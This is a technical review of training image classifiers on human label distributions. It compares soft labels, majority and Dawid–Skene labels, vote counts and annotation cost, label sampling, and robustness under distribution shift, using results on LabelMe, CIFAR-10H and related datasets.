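*A Case for Soft Loss Functions* (Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues, 2020) uses LabelMe, a set of about 10,000 outdoor photographs in eight classes, whose annotators were often unreliable. Each image has an average of 2.5 crowd labels. Only 42% of the 59 annotators were right more than three-quarters of the time, and for 11% of the images nobody chose the expert's label. Uma and colleagues trained on 8,882 images and averaged the results over 30 runs. They also trained a network on 7,000 CIFAR-10H images in ten runs.

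| Training labels | Accuracy on LabelMe | Accuracy on CIFAR-10H |
|---|---|---|
| Expert labels (LabelMe) or original labels (CIFAR-10H) | 97.2% | 65.2% |
| Majority labels | 80.4% | 65.7% |
| Hard labels from the Dawid–Skene model | 83.4% | 65.7% |
| Vote shares | 83.5% | 66.6% |
| Softmax of vote counts | 84.9% | 65.5% |

The Dawid–Skene model estimates which mistakes each annotator tends to make, then picks the most probable class for each image. The softmax version turns the number of votes d_k for each class into a soft label:

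p_k = exp(d_k) / Σ_j exp(d_j)

If two people label a photograph "street" and one labels it "inside city", the vote shares are 0.67 and 0.33. Applying softmax to the vote counts instead gives 0.46 and 0.17, plus 0.06 for each of the six classes that nobody chose. With many votes, softmax sharpens the label. A 30/15/5 split becomes almost exactly a hard label, because exp(30) is more than three million times as large as exp(15). This may explain why the softmax labels did no better than majority labels on CIFAR-10H.

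Soft labels improved accuracy on LabelMe by up to 4.5 percentage points over majority labels, but this is weak evidence for the value of human uncertainty. Plain vote shares account for 3.1 of those points, and the Dawid–Skene labels, which are hard labels, gave almost the same gain. The other 1.4 points came from giving probability to classes that nobody chose, much as label smoothing does. Better label correction and general softening could therefore explain the whole improvement.

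The annotators' average accuracy was only 69%, so there were many errors to correct. If three such people voted independently, their majority label would be right on about 77% to 84% of images, depending on how often they made the same mistake. By contrast, the majority labels in CIFAR-10H almost always match the originals.

In *Learning from Disagreement*, Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues (2021) extended the comparison to six datasets, two of them image sets, and tried discarding disputed items. They measured agreement on each item as the share of annotator pairs who gave the same answer, and removed every item whose agreement was below the dataset's average. A single dissenter is enough to remove a LabelMe photograph with two or three votes.

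On LabelMe, a network trained on majority labels after disputed images were removed reached 86.1% accuracy, compared with 84.7% for one trained on soft labels for all the images. On CIFAR-10H, removing disputed images lowered accuracy from 65.3% to 64.0%, while soft labels raised it to 66.5%. These results suggest that soft labels work better than removing disputed images when annotators disagree because the picture is ambiguous, but worse when they disagree because some of them made mistakes.

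The distinction is less clear for some photographs because LabelMe's classes overlap. Still, a network trained on expert labels matched the expert on 97% of test images. The photographs must therefore contain consistent clues to the expert's choice, which many annotators missed or interpreted differently.

Uma and colleagues conclude that soft labels work best with many judgments per item from reliable annotators. When those conditions do not hold, they found that combining soft labels with expert labels generally improved accuracy. On the two image datasets, however, a network that learned both kinds of label at once had lower accuracy. It scored 96.8% on LabelMe, compared with 97.2% for expert labels alone, and 62.3% on CIFAR-10H, compared with 65.6% for the original labels.

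The CIFAR-10H results also depended on how the votes were used in training. One method treated each class that annotators chose for an image as a separate example, weighted by its number of votes. For any image, this is the soft-label loss multiplied by the number of votes, so the same predictions minimize both losses. Yet the weighted version reached 68.5% accuracy, two percentage points more than ordinary soft labels. That difference is larger than the gain from replacing majority labels with soft ones, so part of the advantage in such comparisons may come from training settings. All these networks were far less accurate than the ones Gheibi and Ghazizadeh trained on similar numbers of CIFAR-10H images, which reached about 86%.

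The ranking of methods changed when Uma and colleagues measured how well networks predicted the crowd's votes. Soft labels did best on LabelMe, with a cross-entropy of 1.64, compared with 3.07 for majority labels and 5.16 for expert labels. A network that gave all eight classes equal probability would score 2.08, so both hard-label networks were far too confident about the crowd's answers, and temperature scaling would probably have helped them a lot.

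The top two systems in a later text competition, *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023), used soft-label training. The competition's main ranking used cross-entropy against human answers, the quantity that soft-label training minimises. The result therefore supports using soft-label training to predict disagreement, but not to improve accuracy.

### Disagreement, training set size and pretraining

Soft labels can add more information when annotators disagree more, but that does not guarantee higher accuracy. In the digit study by Pavlovic and colleagues, soft labels helped more on the artificially ambiguous digits than on ordinary ones. The satellite experts often disagreed about urban classes, but training on their vote shares did not improve accuracy.

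The benefits of soft labels may depend more on near-ties than on disagreement in general. Suppose two similar photographs receive cat-to-dog votes of 26 to 24 and 24 to 26. Their majority labels are opposites, although their soft labels are almost the same. A few different voters could have reversed either majority, so hard labels on such images are nearly random even if every annotator answers carefully. Soft labels avoid this problem. Annotators also disagree on an image with a 40 to 10 split, but a few different voters would not change its majority label.

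Pretraining on a large image collection should reduce the need for soft labels. A network that already has good visual features has less to learn from knowing which classes look alike, and a small classifier trained on fixed features has less room to overfit. Two CIFAR-10H experiments are consistent with this. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh found a gain of 1.2 points from soft labels when training from scratch, while Singh and colleagues found no gain with fixed DINOv2 features.

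But pretraining does not always remove the benefit. The LabelMe networks used features from VGG-16, a pretrained image network, and still gained several points from soft labels. Singh and colleagues also tested text, using fixed pretrained features, and found that soft labels raised accuracy from 51.8% to 55.3% on the ChaosNLI sentence pairs but made no difference on politeness ratings. Votes on the ChaosNLI pairs were probably often nearly tied, because earlier annotators had disagreed on all of them. Pretrained features cannot correct training labels that are wrong or nearly random, which may explain the gains on both LabelMe and ChaosNLI.

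Schmarje and colleagues found that pretraining on ImageNet improved results on many of their datasets and worsened them on others. They ran pseudo-labelling without pretraining on both hard and soft labels, but used a different implementation for each, so comparing those runs would not isolate how pretraining changes the benefit of soft labels. To measure that, researchers would need to train the same network on majority labels and on human label distributions, each with and without pretraining.

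The effect of training set size is also uncertain. The gain on FER+ shows that soft labels can help with 35,000 images, but people disagree much more about emotions than about CIFAR-10 photographs. An experiment would have to vary the number of training images within one dataset to separate the effects of size and disagreement.

### Why the method is hard to use on ImageNet

The standard version of ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. The CIFAR-10H workers received $1.50 for 200 answers. At that rate, 50 answers for each ImageNet training image would cost about $480,000, even if choosing among 1,000 classes were as quick as choosing among ten.

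Collecting these votes would be much slower with 1,000 classes, because nobody can compare that many names at a glance. Many of the classes are also specialised, including more than 100 breeds of dog. Annotators who cannot tell two breeds apart would split their votes even on a clear photograph. A classifier trained on those votes would learn uncertainty that comes from the annotators' lack of knowledge, even though an expert could have given the right answer. Schmarje and colleagues kept to datasets of at most 15,000 images and considered hundreds of classes infeasible, because annotation costs rise with the number of classes.

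Researchers can make the task manageable by showing annotators a short list of likely classes, but the list affects the answers because annotators cannot choose a class that is missing from it. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* found that how the labels are presented to annotators also affects their answers.

Work on ImageNet has instead focused on allowing an image to have several correct labels. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) collected new human labels for the evaluation images and allowed more than one class per image. *Re-Labeling ImageNet* (Yun, Oh and colleagues, 2021) gave the training images several labels tied to different regions of the picture. A strong classifier produced these labels, so the method is closer to knowledge distillation than to training on human label distributions.

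An image with several valid labels is different from one whose single label is uncertain. If annotators judge each class separately, they would all accept both "laptop" and "desk" for a clear photograph of a laptop on a desk. For a blurred photograph of an animal, half might accept only "wolf" and the other half only "husky". Rescaling the answers to add up to one gives 0.5 and 0.5 for both images, which hides the difference. A network can preserve this distinction if it predicts a separate yes-or-no probability for each class instead of using softmax.

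Asking a few annotators for more detail would reduce the number of people needed. However, *Learning from Hard Labels with Additional Supervision on Non-Hard-Labeled Classes* (2025) points out that people often struggle to assign accurate probabilities, so several annotators may still be necessary. The paper proposes adding one piece of information about the other classes to each existing hard label. That would be far cheaper than collecting 50 votes per image, but it would not measure how people's votes split on a particular photograph.

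## How many people must answer, and how should their answers be used?

Fifty answers per image cost too much for most datasets, so researchers need to know how much of the benefit remains with five or ten. Fewer answers describe each image less accurately. Researchers can partly make up for this by asking each person for more information, changing how training uses the answers, or saving extra answers for images that people disagree on.

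### Sampling error with few votes

Suppose 60% of all possible annotators would call a blurred photograph a cat, 30% a dog and 10% a deer. The table shows how often the answers from a random group of annotators would misrepresent this split.

| | 5 votes | 50 votes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the cat share | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| Chance that the cat share is off by 0.2 or more | 65% | 0.6% |
| Chance that nobody says deer | 59% | 0.5% |
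| Chance that cat ties or loses | 32% | 1% |

The average squared distance between the vote shares and the true shares is (1 − ‖p‖²)/n, where n is the number of votes and ‖p‖² is the sum of the squared true shares. Here the true shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so ‖p‖² is 0.46 and the average squared distance is 0.108 for five votes and 0.011 for 50. The hard label "cat" has a squared distance of 0.26. Even five votes therefore give a soft label that is closer to the truth, on average, than a correct majority label.

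Halving the error takes four times as many votes. Schmarje, Grossmann and colleagues (2023) calculate in *Annotating Ambiguous Images* that when half the votes go to a class, the 95% confidence interval for its share is 0.62 wide with ten votes and 0.28 wide with 50. They conclude that an interval narrower than 0.3 requires about 50 votes.

These figures apply to a single image. A classifier learns from thousands of images, and random errors in the labels of similar images partly cancel out. Training may therefore need fewer votes per image than it takes to estimate accurately how people would label each one.

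### Asking each person for more

Collins and colleagues tried to replace many quick votes with a few detailed answers. They recruited 248 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid studies, and showed each of them 25 different CIFAR-10 images plus two repeats. For each image, participants gave:

1. the most probable class, with a probability from 0 to 100
2. a second most probable class with its probability, if they wished
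3. any classes that the image definitely did not show.

The instructions also asked participants to consider how 100 other workers might answer. The resulting dataset, CIFAR-10S, has 6,200 soft labels for 1,000 images, or about six per image. CIFAR-10H annotators had disagreed on most of these images.

Collins and colleagues turned each answer into a soft label by spreading any unassigned probability over the classes that the person had not ruled out. For example, if someone gave truck 70% and automobile 20%, and ruled out all other classes except ship and airplane, then ship and airplane would get 5% each. The soft label for the image is the average of the labels from all annotators.

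Networks trained on these labels performed about as well as networks trained on CIFAR-10H. Cross-entropy against held-out human votes was 1.37 with six detailed answers and 1.33 with about 51 votes, compared with 2.03 for hard labels. Calibration error was 0.203 with the detailed answers and 0.201 with the votes. The 95% intervals for the two kinds of soft label overlap on both measures. However, as described earlier, only 900 of the 7,000 training labels varied in this experiment, which limited how far the results could differ.

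Using fewer people did not save time. The median detailed answer took 32 seconds, so six answers take 192 seconds per image. The median CIFAR-10H vote on the same images took about 1.8 seconds, so 51 votes take about 92 seconds. Collins and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no clear advantage once they count total annotation time.

The 1.8-second figure excludes practice and pauses, though. CIFAR-10H participants took 15 minutes on average to give 200 answers, or 4.5 seconds each. At that rate, 51 answers take about 230 seconds, so the two methods may take about the same time in practice. Detailed answers make most sense when suitable annotators are scarce, as with medical images.

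One objection is that people are bad at stating probabilities. Pavlovic and colleagues cite research in which people showed little general overconfidence on two-choice questions but were markedly overconfident when giving numerical confidence intervals. Collins and colleagues reply that careful questioning can produce reliable probabilities, and that forcing an unsure person to choose one class discards even more information. When they repeated images to check consistency, only about 7% of people changed their top class, and the others changed its probability by 6% on average.

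A person's probabilities can be consistent but inaccurate, since someone can be overconfident in the same way twice. The reply is also a stronger argument against using one hard label per image than against collecting many votes, which show disagreement without requiring anyone to state a number.

Another result from Collins and colleagues suggests that the exact probabilities matter little. They simulated annotators who named their top two classes without probabilities, and assigned each class a probability of one half. Cross-entropy was 1.30, compared with 1.28 for the full answers, and calibration error was 0.180, compared with 0.184. They estimate that naming two classes would take 77 seconds per image for six people, assuming that every part of the detailed answer takes equally long. This option would then require the least annotator time of those considered here, but nobody has timed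 people doing only that task.

Pavlovic and colleagues asked participants to answer "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each digit instead of giving numbers. Participants took about 15 minutes for roughly 70 images, so six people together spent about 75 seconds on each image. These labels produced the calibration benefits described earlier, and Pavlovic and colleagues conclude that 50 annotations are not strictly necessary. Their experiment supports that conclusion for simple digits, but it did not test 50 annotators, so it cannot show how much more a larger group would have added.

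### Training on one vote at a time

Researchers must also decide how to use the votes in training. Soft-label training uses all the vote shares at every step, whereas label sampling draws a new hard label for each image before every pass through the training images. If 60% of the votes for an image are "cat", 30% are "dog" and 10% are "deer", label sampling labels it "cat" in about 120 of 200 passes, "dog" in about 60 and "deer" in about 20.

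The proof by Gheibi and Ghazizadeh that both methods have the same expected loss is short. If the network predicts q and the drawn label is y, the loss is −log q_y. Each class k comes up with probability p_k, so the average loss is:

E[−log q_y] = Σ_k p_k · (−log q_k) = H(p, q)

This is the soft-label cross-entropy. The gradients for single draws, q − e_y, likewise average to the soft-label gradient, q − p, but they vary from draw to draw. To find out by how much, split the gradient into two parts:

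q − e_y = (q − p) + (p − e_y)

The second part averages to zero, so the cross term disappears when both sides are squared and averaged. A hard label has squared length 1, which gives E‖p − e_y‖² = 1 − ‖p‖². Therefore:

E‖q − e_y‖² = ‖q − p‖² + 1 − ‖p‖²

The added variance, 1 − ‖p‖², is zero for a unanimous image and 0.54 for a 60/30/10 split between "cat", "dog" and "deer". A network that already matches this split has a soft-label gradient of zero, but label sampling still pushes its prediction toward whichever label is drawn. The squared length of that push is 0.26 for "cat", 0.86 for "dog" and 1.26 for "deer", which averages to 0.54 when weighted by the split.

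Gheibi and Ghazizadeh also tested multipass, which uses each image's actual votes in a fixed order. For an image with 30 cat, 15 dog and 5 deer votes, multipass shuffles the 50 votes once. The first pass through the training images uses the first vote, the second pass uses the second, and so on. After 50 passes, the list starts again. Every vote is therefore used equally often, whereas label sampling can by chance draw "deer" too often or too rarely.

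The proof applies to a network with fixed parameters. Training changes the parameters at every step, so the two methods can lead to different networks even though their expected losses are equal. In the ten-seed experiment described earlier, label sampling and soft labels gave almost the same accuracy, calibration and cross-entropy. But label sampling reached flatter solutions, where small changes to the parameters raised the loss less. The largest curvature of the loss was 105 for label sampling and 242 for soft labels. Multipass gave similarly flat solutions without fresh random draws, so randomness alone probably does not explain the difference.

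### Does the method matter more when votes are scarce?

To test this, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh drew 5, 10, 25 or 50 votes per image from the CIFAR-10H distributions and trained networks on each set with five random seeds. The table shows cross-entropy against the full human label distributions of held-out images.

| Votes per image | Soft labels | Label sampling | Multipass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.586 | 0.560 | 0.565 |
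| 10 | 0.579 | 0.549 | 0.537 |
| 25 | 0.539 | 0.517 | 0.512 |
| 50 | 0.563 | 0.529 | 0.524 |

Using one vote at a time (multipass) gave a lower loss than soft labels at every number of votes, with similar accuracy. A second version of multipass with a different shuffle also gave a lower loss each time. In nine of the 12 comparisons across both versions, multipass had the lower loss with all five seeds.

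None of the 12 results is statistically significant after the Holm correction for multiple tests, which requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/12, or about 0.004. With five seeds, the smallest p-value the test can give is 1/32, or about 0.031, so the results could not have been significant even if the effect is real. At least eight seeds would have been necessary. The 12 comparisons also provide less evidence than 12 independent ones would, because those with the same number of votes share one soft-label baseline and two of the three methods differ only in their shuffle.

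A plausible reason for an advantage is that five votes often give the wrong shares, and soft-label training repeats those shares on every pass, which may make them easier to memorise. The advantage tended to be larger for images whose sampled votes were further from the full distribution, but the correlation was only about 0.05 to 0.16.

Label sampling also needs to draw new labels often. With the full distributions, its loss was 0.503 when it drew new labels on every pass, and 0.546, 0.605 and 0.669 when it kept each label for 5, 10 and 50 passes. The evidence for label sampling and multipass is weak, but either is a reasonable choice when votes are scarce because neither requires anything extra.

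The sweep also suggests that a few votes give much of the benefit. The baseline is majority labels, which had a loss of 0.728 in the ten-seed experiment. Soft labels from five votes achieved 86% of the improvement from 50 sampled votes, or 65% of the improvement from the full CIFAR-10H distributions in the ten-seed experiment. These percentages are far apart because the experiments used different numbers of seeds and the results are noisy. In the sweep, soft labels did better with 25 votes than with 50.

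### Some measures need more votes than others

Kohli measured this more precisely, but only on text. Kohli trained language models on ChaosNLI, using between 3 and all 100 of the human judgments for each sentence pair. For each number of judgments, the table shows how much of the improvement from hard labels to 100-vote soft labels the models achieved.

| Votes per item | Improvement in KL divergence | Improvement in entropy correlation |
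|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% |
| 5 | 85% | 62% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% |

KL divergence improved little after ten votes, while entropy correlation kept improving until 20 to 50 votes. Kohli explains that KL divergence depends mainly on the share of the most popular class, which a few votes estimate fairly well. Entropy also depends on the smaller shares. Entropies calculated from three votes had a correlation of only 0.44 with those calculated from all 100. The correlation rose to 0.74 with ten votes and 0.85 with 20.

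The same pattern appeared in safety ratings of chatbot conversations, where three votes gave 90% of the improvement in KL divergence and 62% of the improvement in entropy correlation. The explanation should apply to images too, but the numbers may differ because CIFAR-10H has ten classes instead of three and its annotators agree much more often. Kohli also used all 100 votes on separate validation items to decide when to stop training, so a project with only ten votes for every item might do worse.

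A simple correction makes small vote counts more useful. If c_k of n people choose class k, the corrected share is:

p_k = (c_k + α) / (n + Kα)

With three classes, adding α = 1/3 to each count turns votes of 3, 2 and 0 into shares of 0.56, 0.39 and 0.06 instead of 0.6, 0.4 and 0, so a class that nobody happened to choose still gets some probability. With ten votes per item, this correction reduced KL divergence to 0.137, almost the same as the 0.136 from 100 votes, but entropy correlation remained lower, at 0.617 compared with 0.640. With only three votes per item, an α of 1 did harm because it made every label too soft.

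### Careless and biased annotators

More votes reduce random sampling error but not consistent bias. Random clicks soften the label of an obvious cat as much, on average, with 5,000 people as with 50.

A strict accuracy test meant to exclude careless people may also exclude those who honestly see ambiguous images differently. For this reason, Collins and colleagues did not exclude anyone for low accuracy alone. Their annotators' first choice matched the original CIFAR-10 label about 84% of the time, compared with 95% in CIFAR-10H. Part of this gap must come from the images, since their dataset, CIFAR-10S, consists mostly of difficult ones. Testing people on obvious images, as Pavlovic and colleagues did, is a better way to detect carelessness because it does not penalise honest disagreement.

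Annotators work faster when a network suggests a class for them to accept or reject, but their tendency to accept it introduces another bias. *Label Smarter, Not Harder* (2023) proposes using such suggestions and then correcting the vote shares with an estimate of δ, the chance that a person accepts a suggested class they would not otherwise have considered. Suppose δ is 0.1 and the chance of acceptance rises linearly from 0.1 to 1 as the true share rises from 0 to 1. Suggesting "dog" would then raise a true dog share of 0.3 to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.37, and reversing the calculation would recover 0.3.

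Suggestions make annotation about 2.5 times as fast on CIFAR-10H, with an estimated δ of 0.10. On plankton images they make it 4.4 times as fast, but δ is 0.58, so the votes depend heavily on the network's suggestions. Schmarje and colleagues advise against using suggestions when bias matters and they make annotation less than about three times as fast. In their test on images of vertebrae, with five annotations per image, correcting for the suggestions reduced the trained network's KL divergence from 0.211 to 0.183, compared with 0.168 for annotation without suggestions.

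### Extra votes only where people disagree

Most CIFAR-10H images don't need 50 votes. The annotation guide by Schmarje and colleagues recommends collecting a small number of votes for every image and continuing only if people disagree. If a share c of images reaches consensus after 10 votes and the rest receive 50, the average number per image is:

10c + 50(1 − c)

On about 78% of CIFAR-10H images, at least 95% of the votes agree. Using 0.78 for c gives an average of about 19 votes per image, 62% fewer than collecting 50 for every image. The reduction would be smaller if the rule required ten unanimous votes, because an image with 95% agreement has only a 60% chance of getting them.

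Stopping early also gives some images hard labels when they should get soft ones, because ten votes can identify the likely class but often miss mild disagreement. If 10% of people would disagree with the majority about an image, the first ten votes are still unanimous 35% of the time. Schmarje and colleagues consider ten votes reasonable for establishing consensus, and give 0.87 as the lower end of the 95% interval for the winning class's share after ten unanimous votes. That figure is too high, since a true share of 0.87 would produce ten unanimous votes about a quarter of the time. The standard exact calculation gives 0.69.

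A network can also help decide which images need more votes. In *No Need to Sacrifice Data Quality for Quantity*, Klugmann, Mahmood and colleagues (2024) first collect many answers for a small part of a dataset and train a network to predict how people will vote. They accept its confident predictions on the remaining images without asking anyone. For the other images, they use the prediction as a set of starting votes and add people's answers to it. If the prediction counts as 3 cat votes, 1.5 dog votes and 0.5 deer votes, and two people then say dog, the totals become 3, 3.5 and 0.5, and the dog share rises from 0.30 to 0.50.

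They tested the method on street scenes, with questions such as whether a marked box contained a human being, and report that it can save a large majority of the annotation cost. Their experiments also suggest that soft labels from very few votes may help little unless training accounts for the uncertainty in those votes. With 20 answers per box, a network trained on vote shares agreed with the majority on 91.7% of test boxes, compared with 89.3% for one trained on majority labels. On a question about whether traffic signs were partly hidden, with five answers per sign, the figures were 90.8% and 90.6%. A network that also accounted for the uncertainty in five votes reached 92.7%. The two tasks used different annotators, so the number of votes may not be the only reason the gains from vote shares differed.

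Another drawback of the method for soft-label training is that labels from the network alone are a form of knowledge distillation. If the network is confidently wrong about an image, no person will see the image and correct the label.

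## Do the gains survive when the test images change?

Training on human label distributions improved accuracy on every shifted test set that Peterson and colleagues tried. On the most distant set, the gain was probably a little larger than an ordinary improvement on CIFAR-10 would have produced. The evidence for this extra gain comes from one experiment, which had no control trained on labels softened without human data, so the extra gain may not come from the information in the human labels. Later tests rely mainly on cross-entropy, which can fall even if the network doesn't classify more images correctly.

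Peterson and colleagues claimed that soft labels help more as test images get further from the training images, because accuracy rose by one percentage point on CIFAR-10 and by two on ImageNet-Far, the most distant set. But the share of errors that soft labels removed fell from 6.1% on CIFAR-10 to 4.0% on ImageNet-Far. Deciding which measure better describes the benefit requires knowing how much accuracy on distant images normally rises when a classifier gets slightly better on ordinary ones.

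### How accuracy on old and new images moves together

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, measured this for classifiers from about a decade of research. On CIFAR-10 and its newer counterpart CIFAR-10.1, the accuracies lay close to a straight line:

new accuracy = 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7%

Each extra percentage point of accuracy on CIFAR-10 was associated with 1.69 extra points on CIFAR-10.1 (95% interval 1.63 to 1.76). For ImageNet, the corresponding gain was 1.11 points. Gains in percentage points therefore often grow when the test images change, even for classifiers that weren't designed to be robust.

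This line cannot hold for weak classifiers. It predicts that one with 43% accuracy on CIFAR-10 would get nothing right on CIFAR-10.1, although random guessing gives 10%. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found a better fit with the probit scale. The probit of an accuracy, written Φ⁻¹, is the point on a standard normal curve that has that share of the area to its left. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. On this scale:

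Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) ≈ a · Φ⁻¹(original accuracy) + b

The line accounted for 99.5% of the variation among 1,060 classifiers on CIFAR-10.1, and 99.1% among 949 on CINIC-10, which takes its shifted images from ImageNet. Neural networks and much older methods such as nearest neighbours followed the same line. Longer training, different regularisation or a training set of a different size moved a classifier along the line but not off it. The finding about training set size matters here because Peterson and colleagues trained on only 9,000 images.

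Miller and colleagues also describe a simple model that produces such a line. Two classes, y = 1 and y = −1, form round clouds of points with centres at yμ and spread σ. A classifier that separates them with a flat boundary, given by the weights θ, is right on this share of the points:

Φ(θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖))

In the shifted data, the centres move to y(αμ + βΔ), where Δ is a random direction, and the spread becomes γσ. With many dimensions, Δ is almost at right angles to θ, so θ·Δ is close to zero. The shift therefore multiplies the probit of any classifier's accuracy by about α/γ.

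Under this model, a training method can beat the trend only if it produces a classifier that depends on Δ, the direction in which the new images differ. Miller and colleagues suggest that pretraining on other data can supply information about Δ. Human votes might do so too, if the features that make people confuse a deer with a horse also vary in unfamiliar pictures. That is one way to make the prediction by Peterson and colleagues precise, but we cannot tell from the model whether it is true.

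*Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) reports the slopes and offsets for several shifts. The fog and snow are artificial effects added to CIFAR-10 test images.

| Shifted test images | Slope a | Offset b |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.842 | −0.216 |
| CIFAR-10.2, a second newer version | 0.768 | −0.287 |
| CIFAR-10 with fog | 0.834 | −0.228 |
| CIFAR-10 with snow | 0.762 | −0.289 |

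Gains in percentage points can grow on the new images even though all four slopes are below 1, because equal steps on the probit scale correspond to more percentage points near 50% accuracy than near 100%. On the CIFAR-10.1 line, improving from 95% to 96% on CIFAR-10 corresponds to a gain of about 1.7 points on the new images. The networks of Peterson and colleagues improved from 83.5% to 84.5%, which corresponds to a gain of only about 1.1 points.

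### Did soft labels beat the trend?

Effective robustness is the part of a classifier's accuracy on shifted images that the trend does not predict. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* introduced the idea, and *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) writes it as:

ρ(f) = acc_new(f) − β(acc_orig(f))

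Here β(acc_orig(f)) is the accuracy on new images that the trend predicts for classifier f. Positive effective robustness does not by itself make a classifier useful. Suppose a classifier on the CIFAR-10.1 line has accuracies of 95% on the original images and 87.9% on the new ones. If it is changed to guess at random half the time, these fall to 52.5% and 48.9%. The trend predicts only 43.5% on the new images for a classifier with 52.5% original accuracy, so the changed classifier has an effective robustness of 5.4 points, even though it is much less accurate on both sets of images.

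For this reason, *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) also measures relative robustness, the direct change in accuracy on shifted images. A worthwhile technique should improve both measures. Soft-label training improves relative robustness, with a gain of two points on ImageNet-Far.

None of these papers includes the calculation needed for the first test. On the probit scale, accuracy rose by 0.041 on CIFAR-10 (from 0.974 to 1.015) and by 0.050 on ImageNet-Far (from −0.015 to 0.035). A trend would need a slope of 1.22 (0.050/0.041) to explain the whole gain on ImageNet-Far, and all four slopes in the table are well below that.

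The slope for ImageNet-Far is unknown, but the other four lines suggest a way to estimate it. Random guessing gives 10% accuracy on the original images, and at that accuracy all four lines predict between 9.7% and 10.3% on the shifted images. If the ImageNet-Far line also passes through 10% on both sets, and through the hard-label networks' result, its slope is about 0.56. The table shows how much of the two-point gain each assumed slope would explain.

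| Assumed slope | Gain the trend predicts | Gain left over |
|---|---|---|
| 0.56 (line through random guessing) | 0.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 0.762 (as for snow) | 1.2 points | 0.8 points |
| 0.842 (as for CIFAR-10.1) | 1.4 points | 0.6 points |
| 1.22 (needed to explain everything) | 2.0 points | 0 |

On these estimates, an ordinary improvement accounts for roughly half to two-thirds of the gain on ImageNet-Far, and soft labels added another 0.6 to 1.1 points. This supports the claim that the benefit grows with shift, but this extra gain is much smaller than you would expect from the doubling from one point to two.

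Rounding does not remove the excess. The published accuracies have one decimal place, so the slope needed to explain the full gain could be anywhere from about 1.05 to 1.42, but even the lowest value is above the measured slopes. The choice of scale matters a little more. With log-odds instead of probits, the line through random guessing leaves an excess of 0.9 points instead of 1.1. The probit scale is not clearly the right one, because *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020) found that two joined straight segments fitted 66 ImageNet classifiers as well as the probit line did.

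A larger worry is that the excess of 0.6 to 1.1 percentage points could be ordinary scatter around the trend. Miller and colleagues conjecture that conventionally trained classifiers stay within one point of the trend for shifts such as CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1. Averaging over eight types of network should reduce the scatter, and Peterson and colleagues found higher accuracy for every type on every test set. But they did not report how much the excess varied between types, so its statistical uncertainty is unknown.

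Results from other techniques also suggest caution. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* tested 204 models. Only a few had both positive effective robustness and positive relative robustness, and none had a large amount of both. Miller and colleagues cite earlier findings that models trained with adversarial training, data augmentation and other interventions did not perform above the trend on several natural shifts. Even networks pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 stayed on the usual trend line for newer versions of CIFAR-10.

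It is fair to test human labels separately, because most of those techniques only change how a network learns, whereas the 511,400 human answers add information about the images. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* notes that more images from the same source do not change effective robustness, but human votes add a different kind of information. That information did not necessarily cause the excess in the 2019 experiment, because the human labels were also softer than the original ones and sometimes corrected them.

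A direct test would require modest resources. Researchers could train hard-label networks on slightly more images until they reached 84.5% on CIFAR-10, then compare them with the soft-label networks on ImageNet-Far. Since training-set size moves networks along the trend, any remaining difference would be effective robustness. Adding networks with label smoothing at the same accuracy would show whether softness alone produces that difference.

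### Shifts where the trend fails

The trend is weak for some shifts, including ones that matter in practice. In Camelyon17, classifiers decide whether patches of tissue images from several hospitals contain tumour. Miller and colleagues trained networks on images from three hospitals and tested them on a fourth. Networks with 95% accuracy at the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at the new one. Averaging each type of network over ten training runs did not remove this spread. Baek and colleagues found that the line explained only 26% of the variation.

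Random noise is another exception. The line explained 44% of the variation between classifiers when Miller and colleagues added independent noise to every pixel of CIFAR-10 images, but 93% when the noise had the same statistical structure as the photographs, in which neighbouring pixels tend to vary together. Their simple model predicts this difference, because the straight line depends on the shift preserving the shape of the data. Baek and colleagues also cite later work that found a curved relation, or found that classifiers with higher accuracy on familiar images did worse on new ones.

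For these shifts, a small gain on familiar images is a poor guide to results on new ones. Soft labels could help a lot or do harm, and an experiment would need many training runs to determine which.

### How cross-entropy can fall without better recognition

Peterson and colleagues regard cross-entropy as even clearer evidence for their claim, because soft labels reduced it by 29% on CIFAR-10 and by 38% on ImageNet-Far. But cross-entropy depends heavily on how confident a network is when it is wrong, and networks are wrong far more often on images that are less like the training data.

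Suppose a classifier gets half the images right. It gives the true class a probability of 0.95 when right and 0.005 when wrong. Its cross-entropy is:

−½ log(0.95) − ½ log(0.005) = 2.67

A second classifier gives the same answers with less confidence, so that the true class gets 0.85 when the answer is right and 0.03 when it is wrong:

−½ log(0.85) − ½ log(0.03) = 1.83

The loss drops by 31% although accuracy is still 50%. Lower confidence adds 0.06 to the loss through the correct answers and subtracts 0.90 through the wrong ones. On a test set where 95% of the answers are right, the same change would add 0.106 through the correct answers and subtract 0.090 through the wrong ones, so the loss would rise from 0.31 to 0.33. Lowering confidence by the same amount can therefore increase the loss slightly on familiar images and reduce it a lot on images unlike the training data.

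Temperature scaling could produce nearly the same change. If all the remaining probability lies on one other class, a temperature of 1.6 lowers a probability of 0.95 to 0.86 and raises one of 0.005 to 0.035. The average loss across the two falls from 2.67 to 1.75, and the predicted classes stay the same. The 2019 experiment did not include a hard-label network with its temperature fitted on unshifted images and then tested on the shifted ones. For a fair comparison, the soft-label network would need the same adjustment.

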